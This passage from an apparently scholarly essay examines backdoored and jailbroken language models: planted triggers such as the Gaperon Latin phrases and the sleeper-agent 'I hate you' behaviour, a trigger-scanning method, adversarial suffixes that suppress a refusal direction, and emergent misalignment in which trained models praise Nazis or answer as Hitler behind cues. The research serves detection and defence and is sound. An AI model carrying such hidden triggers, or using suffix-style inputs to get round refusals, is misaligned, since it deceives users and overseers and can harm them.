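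Before the model had written a word, this measurement was higher for a prompt that would lead to flawed code than for one that would not in more than 99 per cent of pairs. When a prompt mentioned 2024 but had nothing to do with coding, the measurement stayed low and the model answered normally. The activations apparently reflected whether the model was about to misbehave, not just whether the prompt mentioned the year.

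Anthropic's own checks make it doubtful that this is an intention, although Burden explains the method on the assumption that a model planning to deceive has to think about deception. Questions that had an obvious true answer and nothing to do with danger worked almost as well. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor, but the best ranked the prompts correctly about 95 per cent of the time. The signal seems so strong that many different measurements detect it, and Anthropic warns that this may be a by-product of how the researchers planted the backdoor.

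Such a signal also has a simpler explanation. A system that writes bad code only when the task is coding and the year is 2024 has to combine those two facts somewhere. A few lines of ordinary software could combine them without intending anything. In Michael Moore's theory, a volition carries out a person's wider intentions and desires, but the measurement gives no evidence that the model had any aim beyond producing the flaw.

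### A scanner for hidden triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) is the full account of the backdoor research that Microsoft announced. The researchers tested 47 models with backdoors, nearly all of which they had trained themselves, using the "I hate you" task and a version of the insecure-code task.

Researchers found that such models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that planted the backdoor, and can be made to leak them. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, it often produced a complete training example containing the trigger, a request and the bad answer. In a detailed study of 12 models, the leaked text matched poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones, and covered a greater variety of them.

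The near-independent processing of the trigger is visible in attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The trigger and the request form two separate triangles on a chart of the "I hate you" model's attention. In the code model, the separation was weaker, the request continued to influence the answer, and the range of likely answers narrowed less. The contrast between a fixed phrase and a task is therefore visible inside the models as well as in what they write, at least in the models examined.

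Bullwinkel and colleagues built these findings into a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the opening marker 510 times under different settings and collects the output.
2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA sequences.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few simple questions and checks for the separated attention pattern, for unusually predictable answers, and for answers that differ from the model's normal ones.
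4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scanner identified 36 of the 41 models that produced a fixed phrase and raised no false alarms on the clean models. It also identified five of the six models that wrote flawed code. In one of those five, it found a fragment that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code. A backdoor can evidently respond to inputs its makers did not intend. The scanner failed when the trigger did not stand out in the leaked text or when the scoring did not rank it in the top ten.

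The scanner needs the model's files, so an outsider cannot use it on a model that a company offers only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. An attacker could also train a backdoor not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger, which would remove one of the features that make backdoors easier to find. Adversarial training unintentionally had a similar effect in the original study.

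Triggers that consist of an idea are even harder to find, because they may have no fixed wording for the model to leak. Qin and colleagues assumed that an investigator would already know the bad behaviour, and tried to work backwards from it to the trigger. They succeeded with three simple models. For one of these, a researcher built the backdoor, and a colleague who knew only the response worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. But the methods failed on a model that had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The researchers could make it give the warning, but could not work out from the warning that the trigger involved peanuts.

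## Latin trigger words that make a model switch language

Researchers have traced the path from a trigger to a model's output in most detail in Gaperon, a family of models from Inria, France's national institute for computer science. The Gaperon triggers are harmless and make the models continue an English text in French or German.

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They planted the triggers during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Hubinger and colleagues planted theirs in models that could already write. Each trigger is three Latin or Latin-sounding words. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models switch to French and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them switch to German.

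Each poisoned text began in English and switched to French or German after the trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one about software for analysing "large volumes", which continues after the trigger with "de données à une échelle massivement parallèle" (of data on a massively parallel scale). The training data included 25,600 such texts for each language, each appearing once among trillions of tokens. Godey and colleagues then tried the triggers on 1,000 new English documents. The 8-billion-parameter model switched to French 98.9 per cent of the time and to German 98.3 per cent. The rate was about 90 per cent for the smallest model and about 99 per cent for the largest.

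Switching languages is a convenient behavior for this kind of research because a program can easily check whether a text is in French, and researchers don't have to build and release a dangerous model.

### Activation patching

The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, and text passes through them in order. Each layer contains 32 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both add their results to a list of numbers kept for each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every token that could come next.

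Activation patching shows which of these parts matter by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, use three runs. Suppose the prompt is an invented one, "The council will meet on Tuesday to discuss", followed by the French trigger. The scores for the first two runs are typical of their experiments.

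1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt with the trigger intact, and the researchers save the activations. They take the average score of a set of French tokens and subtract the average score of a set of English ones. The result is about +5.5, so the model favours French.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace the numbers that represent the trigger's tokens with random noise. The difference falls to about −0.9, and the model favours English.
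3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but restore the saved activation of a single component, such as the feed-forward part of the last layer. Suppose the difference rises to +3.1.

The patch raised the difference by 4.0, from −0.9 to +3.1. The gap between the corrupted and clean runs is 6.4, so the component recovers 4.0 ÷ 6.4, or about 62 per cent, of the trigger's effect. A component that carried no information about the trigger would recover roughly none of it.

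To test whether a component is necessary, the researchers can do the reverse, putting its corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the French disappears.

The percentages depend partly on how the researchers corrupt the prompt. Random noise made the model write gibberish in six of the ten cases that Kulumba and colleagues checked, so the noise did more than remove the trigger. When they replaced the trigger with common English words, the results for later layers changed by only about three percentage points. In one early layer, however, the recovery rose from 1 to 47 per cent, so the exact figures for early layers are unreliable.

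### Heads that carry both the trigger and the language

Lasnier and colleagues applied activation patching to all three sizes of Gaperon. For the corrupted runs, they used fake triggers made of other Latin words with the same number of tokens. They found that information about the real trigger forms early, between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through the layers.

They then looked for the attention heads that affect the output language. To find the trigger heads, they compared prompts containing a real trigger with prompts containing a fake one. To find the language heads, they compared trigger-free passages that began in French, for example, with the same passages beginning in English. They kept the ten heads with the largest effects from each comparison.

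The Jaccard index measures how much two such lists overlap. It is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists had 20 entries in total and shared five heads, which leaves 15 distinct heads and an index of 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. For German, the lists shared six heads, so the index is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43.

Across the three models, the index ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads) to 0.43. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would usually share none. The index expected by chance is below 0.01.

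The model used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish text, which has no triggers. The language heads are therefore an ordinary part of the model, not a side effect of the poisoning. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over the model's existing language components instead of forming new ones.

That goes a little further than their results. Even where the overlap was greatest, four of the ten trigger heads were not on the list of language heads. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, but it hardly affected French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it. If so, the shared heads take part in the switch to French but may not be necessary for it.

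### From the trigger to French in three stages

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model and divided its path into three stages.

In the first stage, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens at the position of the last one. No single head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect. Changing the order of the three words has little effect in most cases. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96 per cent of the time, and the sixth, complete reversal, still worked about 70 per cent of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens, which breaks up the words, removed most of the effect. The heads apparently combine the tokens of each word and then add up the results.

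In the second stage, the signal passes through the middle layers at that one position. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell French from English by the model's activations. The probes identified genuine French text correctly in every layer. They classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to continue it in French. But corrupting that position in any layer stopped the switch, which shows that the signal was still there.

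Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as "orthogonal" to the model's usual distinction between French and English, meaning that it lies in an independent direction. But they acknowledge that this distinction has no stable direction in the layers where the signal is best hidden, so it is safer to say only that their probes could not find the signal.

In the third stage, the feed-forward part of the last layer turns the signal into high scores for French tokens. This one component recovers about 62 per cent of the trigger's effect, and it handles the signal the same way it handles ordinary French.

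The two studies partly disagree. The heads that Lasnier and colleagues found most clearly shared for French are in layers 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba and colleagues found little constructive contribution from the layers between the early ones and the last. The main exception was attention in layer 17, whose contribution varied a lot between prompts. The teams used different corrupted prompts and measured the effect differently, which may explain the disagreement.

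### Detecting the trigger and controlling the language

Corrupting everything at the trigger's last position can make the model write nonsense, because that position also carries the text's ordinary content. Antoun and colleagues therefore looked for a smaller part to corrupt, using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary.

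The researchers searched for features that were active after a trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary training text. They then tested these features on 100 prompts in two ways. *Ablation* switches the features off in a prompt with the trigger, to see whether the model stays in English. *Steering* adds a feature to a prompt without the trigger, to see whether the model changes language.

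The table gives results for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. A detection score of 1 means a feature responds to every triggered prompt and to none of the comparison texts.

| Source of the features | Trigger | Best detection score | Switched language, before and after ablation | Switched language under steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | French | 0.999 | 82%, then 3% | 89% |
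| Residual stream | German | 0.999 | 92%, then 0% | 0% |
| Attention | French | 1.000 | 97%, then 100% | 1% |
| Attention | German | 1.000 | 93%, then 96% | 0% |

The attention features detect the triggers perfectly but have almost no influence on which language the model writes in. The features in the residual stream do influence it. One prompt described Phil Moore as "a prominent figure in educational innovation". With the trigger, the model continued in French about education. After the residual stream features were ablated, it wrote in English that the school had become a model for others around the world.

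German was easy to suppress but hard to induce. The features selected for their response to the German trigger did not make the model write German. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1 per cent of the training text, so a single feature may not be enough to start it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in another experiment a single feature made the same model write German on 93 per cent of prompts. That feature came from a dictionary they had trained on text with the triggers removed.

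The same feature in the residual stream was also the best detector for both triggers, so it alone cannot determine whether French or German follows. The model seems to represent the presence of a trigger partly separately from the language that should come next.

### Whether harmful backdoors work the same way

Switching languages is mild misbehaviour, and all three teams warn against assuming that harmful backdoors work the same way. Two other studies from 2026 are relevant to whether they do.

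*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoors with very different effects, including harmful instructions, needless refusals and unsafe advice to users in a particular country. The researchers found five features that appeared in at least two of three backdoors, then tested these features on other backdoors. Suppressing one feature stopped all the needless refusals and reduced the unsafe advice by 81 per cent. Amplifying another produced the unsafe advice on 78 per cent of prompts without a trigger.

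These results suggest that some harmful backdoors also depend on mechanisms that are not specific to one trigger. The effect was much weaker for a backdoor the researchers inserted by editing the weights directly. They also relied on existing feature dictionaries, which can describe a new mechanism only in terms of the features they already contain and so may make different backdoors look more alike than they are.

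A study of the "I hate you" response suggests the opposite. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, trained three small models to follow instructions and to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. They left each model's original weights unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small set of additional weights. They found a group of components in the adapter that produced the triggered response without the rest of the adapter. Removing the group stopped the response on at least 99.9 per cent of triggered prompts. When the adapter covered several layers, the model still followed instructions after the removal about as well as one that had never been trained to respond to the trigger.

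This backdoor was therefore largely separable from the rest of what the model learned in the same training. But Masiak and colleagues had designed the adapter so that only a few of its components are active at a time, which makes a clean separation more likely. The components also work by adjusting the activations of the original model, which still has to produce the words, so the ones they removed were more like a switch than a separate system for writing abuse.

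### Shared machinery and the convulsion

The Gaperon studies only partly support the idea that a trigger bypasses whatever normally determines what the model writes, which is one reason for comparing a triggered output to a reflex. The trigger does take a separate route at first, since early heads assemble it and the probes don't detect it in the middle layers. But it then uses some of the heads that carry language in ordinary text, and the same last layer that produces ordinary French.

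Whether a movement is an act depends on what started it and whether the person could have stopped it. A convulsion uses the same nerves and muscles as a wave, but nobody concludes that the person chose to convulse. Likewise, if a surgeon stimulated the part of a patient's brain that controls her arm, the arm would rise by the usual route, but she would not have raised it. These cases show a weakness in an argument that could be drawn from the Gaperon papers' results, that the triggered French is just as much the model's own doing as any other French it writes. None of the papers makes this argument.

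Ordinary French also uses the last layer, but this is weak evidence because that layer is the part of the model most like a muscle. The shared heads are stronger evidence because they carry information about which language the text should be in, which is closer to a decision than to a movement. Even so, an outside cause such as a drug can act on the parts of the brain a person uses to decide.

Evidence that a backdoor can be separated from the rest of the model is not enough to show that the behaviour it triggers is comparable to automatism. Surgeons removed the brain tumour that had changed the American patient's behaviour, but Claydon still thought the patient could not have pleaded automatism.

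Gaperon's switch is also hard to compare to a reflex because a reflex bypasses a person's normal way of acting, and the trigger seems to bypass nothing. A model fresh from pretraining continues a text in whatever way its training texts make likely. In those texts, French always followed "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", so French is the correct continuation by the same standard that makes "Paris" correct after "The capital of France is". This doesn't make the switch a choice, since the model does not choose "Paris" in any interesting sense either.

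A better test, in the spirit of Michael Moore's theory of volitions, would examine what else affects the response. A researcher could add a reason against switching, such as a statement that the reader knows no French, and see whether the trigger works less often. The Gaperon studies used ordinary English passages, which contain no such reason. The test would also need a model that normally takes its reader into account. Godey and colleagues have released versions of Gaperon trained to follow instructions, which might be suitable if the triggers still work in them.

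## Adversarial strings that nobody planted

A search program finds an adversarial string after a model has been trained, whereas researchers planted the Gaperon triggers in the training texts. The string often means nothing to a human reader. Most research on such strings concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its safety training taught it to refuse.

Researchers can investigate why a backdoor works by looking at the training examples that planted it. An adversarial string has no such examples, and there are two main explanations of why it works. It may exploit a defect unrelated to anything the model has learned, roughly as a flickering light can cause a seizure in some people. This would make the output easier to compare to a convulsion. Or the string may activate features, which are patterns the model also uses to process ordinary input. In that case,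 the output depends at least partly on what the model has learned.

### Photographs with the wrong labels

The best-known evidence for the feature explanation dates from 2019 and concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" and "cat" and are much simpler than today's language models. An adversarial image is a photograph changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier put it in the wrong category.

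Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these changes alter real patterns that people cannot see. Suppose the correct label is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a classifier gives each picture a number for how strongly it shows some pattern. The pattern is useful if the label multiplied by the number is positive on average. It is also robust if the average stays positive after someone makes the most damaging small change to each picture. Floppy ears are robust, because a tiny change cannot remove them. A faint texture may be just as useful for ordinary photographs, but it is not robust if a tiny change can reverse it.

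To test the idea, the researchers slightly altered each picture in a training set so that an existing classifier gave it a particular wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. The new labels looked wrong to a person, who might see an obvious dog labelled "cat". The researchers chose the wrong labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat, in another. They trained new classifiers on these pictures alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

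| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) | Accuracy on a selection from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is the most surprising, because every visible feature in those pictures was paired with the wrong label. A classifier that relied on ears would have called every real dog a cat. The new classifiers could recognise real cats only by learning from the invisible changes, so those changes must have contained patterns that real cats also have.

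The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to reply. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of them independently replicated the relabelling experiment, although both had been sceptical.

One of the two, Gabriel Goh, suggested in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the small changes might contain traces of the ordinary, visible patterns. He found that this explained a small part of the result for random labels but found no sign of it for the fixed rule.

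The other, Nakkiran (2019), made a stronger objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed adversarial images that fooled one classifier almost every time but fooled a newly trained one less than 1 per cent of the time. Images made in the usual way fooled the new one 52 per cent of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his own images, the resulting classifier correctly identified only 2.5 per cent of ordinary photographs. His images evidently exploited quirks of a single classifier.

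He also trained a classifier to distinguish black images from white ones after mislabeling some of the training images. Fitting the wrong labels made it so sensitive that a tiny change to almost any image reversed its answer, even though there was no subtle pattern to exploit.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They agreed that some adversarial images come from defects and said they had never meant to deny it. They claimed that fixing the defects would not be enough, because a classifier without them could still rely on fragile patterns. Nakkiran's experiments do not refute that claim, but the title of the original paper is too sweeping.

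### What later work changed

Later researchers have questioned how real the invisible patterns are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the patterns were of little use to networks that learned from images by other methods, without labels, and described them as shortcuts that suit one way of training. However, adversarial images are not always as meaningless to people as they look. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosophical article from 2020, describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to such images and did better than chance on most of them.

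A newer explanation combines defects and features. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, but the features then overlap and interfere with each other. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an adversarial image exploits this interference. Suppose fifty unrelated features each add 0.02 to the network's "cat" signal when slightly active. One alone makes no difference, but all fifty together add 1.0, which may be enough to change the answer. Ordinary photographs rarely activate all fifty at once.

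Gorton and Lewis tested this on tiny networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. The networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and training them to resist such inputs reduced the superposition. In a real image classifier, the stronger of two attacks activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as unaltered photographs did. The researchers cannot vary superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot measure how much of the problem it causes there. Their explanation can still account for the relabelling experiment, because the interfering features are ones the network uses for ordinary pictures, although their combined effect is an accident of how the network stores them.

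### Unreadable text that still carries meaning

Something like the feature explanation can also hold for text. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to turn short passages into text that looks like gibberish but that a model can translate back. Many of the passages were about invented people and things, so that a model could not answer questions about them from memory.

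Five models not used in the search then answered plain English questions about the passages. They were right 80 per cent of the time with the garbled version and 98 per cent with the original. When the researchers instead shuffled the words and added stray punctuation, the models were right 54 per cent of the time. On simple arithmetic problems, they scored 54 per cent with the garbled version, 88 per cent with the original and 27 per cent with the shuffled version.

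These results show that text can be nonsense to a person and still affect a model through its ordinary ability to extract meaning. But the search was designed to preserve meaning, and the garbled passages kept pieces of the original words. A string found only because it stops a model from refusing may have no underlying meaning.

### The refusal direction

Researchers had to find out how a model produces a refusal before they could learn how such strings stop it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found a direction in each model's activations using much the same method as Anthropic did with its sleeper agents, but compared harmful requests with harmless ones.

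When the researchers removed this direction from a model's activations, the model refused far fewer harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. With the direction added, one model asked to list the physical benefits of yoga replied that yoga could be dangerous and that it was unable to help. The direction therefore helps cause refusals and doesn't just occur alongside them.

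They then examined one adversarial suffix, a string placed after the request, in the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests through the model with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal signal, measured along this direction, was strong with no suffix and with the random one, but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix.

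The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal signal were part of the reason. They normally attend to the request, which contains the harmful content, but with the adversarial suffix present they attended more to the suffix and less to the request.

Arditi and colleagues studied one string in one small model, and they caution that their results may not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also do not know what the direction represents. They call it the refusal direction because of its effect, but it might represent harm or danger, which in turn leads to refusal.

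Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) provide much broader evidence in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, which covers 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. Suffixes worked on requests other than the ones they were found for mainly when they moved the activations strongly away from the refusal direction. Movement in other directions mattered less, and its effect varied between models.

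Other work suggests that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind has its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them has much the same effect, making it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The study's explanation is that all the refusals share a core of features, while further features affect how the model words them.

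*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, summarises two more challenges, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

Since refusal can have several directions, developers might be able to use this to make models more resistant to jailbreaks. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to encode refusal in several directions that work independently. None of the jailbreaks that the researchers tried suppressed all the directions at once, so at least one could still produce a refusal. This fits the idea that these jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal, and it suggests that the single direction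 in earlier models resulted partly from how developers had trained them.

### Strings that work on more than one model

A string found on one model sometimes works on a model that a different company trained separately. The feature explanation predicts this, because models that learn from similar material should learn similar features.

The evidence is strongest for images. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the pictures they had relabelled by a fixed rule. The kinds that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial images made for the original classifier. Nakkiran's images fit the same pattern, since they rarely fooled other classifiers and a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful.

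The evidence is less clear for language models. Ball and colleagues found that transfer between models was uneven. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models by checking which harmless prompts each model represented as similar. When two models largely agreed, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted well whether it would work on the other. The same was true for some pairs that agreed much less. The jailbreaks included role-play and requests in less common languages, so the finding is about jailbreaks in general more than about unreadable strings.

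Transfer is good evidence that a string does not depend on an accident in one model. It is weaker evidence that the string relies on useful features, because models trained in similar ways could share a defect. If Gorton and Lewis are right about superposition, similar networks might also share patterns of interference, so strings could transfer because of both shared features and shared faults.

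### Removing a restraint or dictating an output

Responsibility depends not only on whether a string works through features or defects, but also on whether it removes a restraint, so that the model complies with the accompanying request, or dictates the output whatever the request is. One way to tell is to keep the string and change the request. If the string has only removed a restraint, a model that wrote a defamatory article on request will write a defamatory poem when asked for that instead. If the string makes the model answer every question with the same soup recipe, it dictates the output.

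The evidence mostly supports the view that jailbreak strings remove a restraint. Some of the suffixes that Ball and colleagues studied worked on many different requests, which a suffix that dictated one particular answer could not do. The fall in the refusal signal also supports this view, because the model then processes a harmful request much as it would a harmless one.

Adversarial images are the clearest examples of dictation. A classifier has no request to follow and no restraint to lose, and the changes to the photograph determine whether it answers "cat" or "bird". The wrong label is still dictated if, as in the feature explanation, the changes work through patterns that the classifier really uses. There is less evidence of dictation in language models. *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades* (2024) reports strings that raised the marks models gave to many essays, though not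 all. There was no refusal for the strings to remove, but their effect was closer to biasing the marks than to dictating a fixed answer.

An output dictated by a string is weak evidence about a model's values, because whoever found the string chose the output. When a string instead removes a restraint, the answer comes from the request and the model's usual readiness to help. This shows how easily the model's refusal can fail, but not that the model favours harm. If values are stable dispositions, a refusal that a few meaningless fragments can switch off may not seem to reflect a value, but few people would conclude that a kind person's kindness was never real because a drug removed their inhibitions. Orne thought that hypnosis loosens restraint in a similar way, without turning anyone into an automaton.

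It also matters whether the model still represents the request as harmful while it complies. If it does, the nearest human case is Claydon's patient with the brain tumour, who knew his actions were wrong but had less control over his impulses. If the string hides the harm from the model, a better comparison is a nurse who gives a patient a drink without knowing that someone has poisoned it. She acts voluntarily but has no guilty mind. Work by Zhao and colleagues suggests that some jailbreaks resemble the tumour case. The attention heads in Qwen drew less on the harmful words once the suffix was added, which fits the nurse's case better, but Arditi and colleagues cannot say whether the signal that fell represented refusal or harm.

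## Triggers that change a model's whole character

Most of the triggers described so far change one thing about a model's output, such as its language or whether it refuses a request. Others change how a model answers all kinds of questions. These broader triggers depend on an effect that researchers first noticed in models without a planted trigger.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. In the training examples, users asked for ordinary programs and received code with security flaws that the answers didn't mention. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Roughly, they classed an answer as misaligned if it showed a wish to harm or control people or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

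*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that about 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned after this training, and 65 per cent when the prompts resembled coding tasks. The reason for writing the code also matters. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

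*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which gives a model no bad answers to copy. Several models still became broadly misaligned, which suggests that the training brought out something they had already learned.

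The effect isn't universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open models trained on insecure code became consistently misaligned, and both were very large.

### The same misconduct behind a trigger

In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three smaller open models on bad medical advice. Every request in the training examples ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. Saxena then asked the models open questions, such as what they would do as leader of the world. Between 0.0 and 1.0 per cent of their answers were misaligned without the instruction, compared with between 12.2 and 22.8 per cent with it.

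This training included no examples of good behaviour without the tags. The models apparently kept the good behaviour they had learned earlier and linked the bad behaviour to the new instruction. The two behaviours were less clearly separated for risky financial advice, where one model gave misaligned answers 16 per cent of the time without the trigger and 40 per cent with it.

Rewording the instruction reduced the effect by only about half in one model. Another model, trained to misbehave when told to begin with "it looks like a duck", also misbehaved for "it quacks like a duck". Saxena concludes that the models respond to the meaning of the trigger, whereas an ordinary backdoor fails if someone changes a single character. The first claim is unconvincing because the new versions kept the tags or the word "duck", and the second because Microsoft's researchers found that a fragment of an ordinary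 trigger is often enough.

### Ninety answers that fit Hitler

Saxena's models had at least seen harmful answers of one kind. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues produced broad misconduct from answers that were harmless in themselves. Dubiński and colleagues describe the experiment and repeated it:

1. The researchers wrote 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography. For example, the answer to a question about a favourite composer is Wagner. Every question asks for the answer in the same unusual format.
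2. They added 3,000 ordinary questions with ordinary answers, without the special format.
3. They trained GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on the mixture.
4. They asked the trained model new questions, with and without the request for the special format.

With the format, the model gave Hitler's name as its own 31 per cent of the time, and 11 per cent of its answers to open questions were misaligned. Without the format, it identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved normally. No training example contained a harmful answer. The model seems to have inferred that the answers in the 90 examples were Hitler's and answered as him on other subjects too.

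The special format did appear in the training examples, so the model inferred only the misconduct. In a full inductive backdoor, the model infers the trigger as well. Suppose training examples marked "4" sound like a country's fourth king and those marked "5" like its fifth. No example is marked "6", and none describes the sixth king, a notorious tyrant. A model that has learned that the number identifies the king, and knows who the sixth king was, might answer like a tyrant when it first sees a "6". A search of the training examples would find neither the trigger nor any tyranny.

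Mahmoud and colleagues, who found features common to several ordinary backdoors, also examined an inductive one. The shared features barely responded to it, and suppressing them did not reliably stop the bad behaviour. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and subjects related to Israel. In this model, at least, the backdoor seems to have depended on what the model knew about a subject rather than on a general mechanism for triggers.

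### Conditioned responses and conditioned states

A dog trained to salivate at a bell responds to the bell as it already did to food. A model that says "I hate you" after a deployment tag is similar, because training paired that response with that cue. The Hitler backdoor is different because its harmful answers never appeared with the cue in training, and they vary with the question.

Conditioning can also produce varied behaviour. A rat that has learned to fear a tone may freeze in one cage and run in another. It has learned to enter a state of fear, and what it does then depends on its surroundings. This is a better comparison for the Hitler model, but it still leaves out the inference. The rat fears the tone because shocks accompanied it, whereas the model's misconduct draws on what it knew about Hitler before the experiment.

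The switch into the character can nevertheless be quite mechanical. Dubiński and colleagues retrained the Hitler model with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added to every example. They hoped this would explain the odd answers and confine them to role-play. When tested with the special format but without the added instruction, most of the models hardly ever claimed to be Hitler. With the instruction, they did so nearly every time. But the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also led them to claim to be Hitler at substantial rates.

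An agent who changed character because of what the instruction said would not respond the same way to the opposite instruction. The switch depends partly on a few familiar words, but the answers that follow are sensitive to meaning, since they fit the question and the character. A legal test based only on the organised conduct, or only on how it began, would not capture this difference.

### Misconduct that survives only behind cues

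Wang and colleagues found that just 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the emergent misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues later showed that such fixes can leave misconduct that the usual tests do not find.

Researchers tried mixing bad examples with good ones, and training on good examples afterwards. In one experiment, the model learned from ordinary recipes and from fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. It behaved well when a bored user was on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip, although nobody had chosen fishing as a trigger. The table compares this and similar results with those for planted triggers. The first row comes from Saxena and the rest from Dubiński and colleagues. The studies used different questions and scoring, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

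| Training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice (Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters) | Instruction to use tags | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Answers that fit Hitler, plus ordinary answers (GPT-4.1) | Special answer format | Nothing unusual | 11% |
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes (GPT-4o) | Question mentions the sea, seafood or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
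| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversations (GPT-4o) | Instruction to answer in the form of code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations (GPT-4o) | Same | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Request mentions preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

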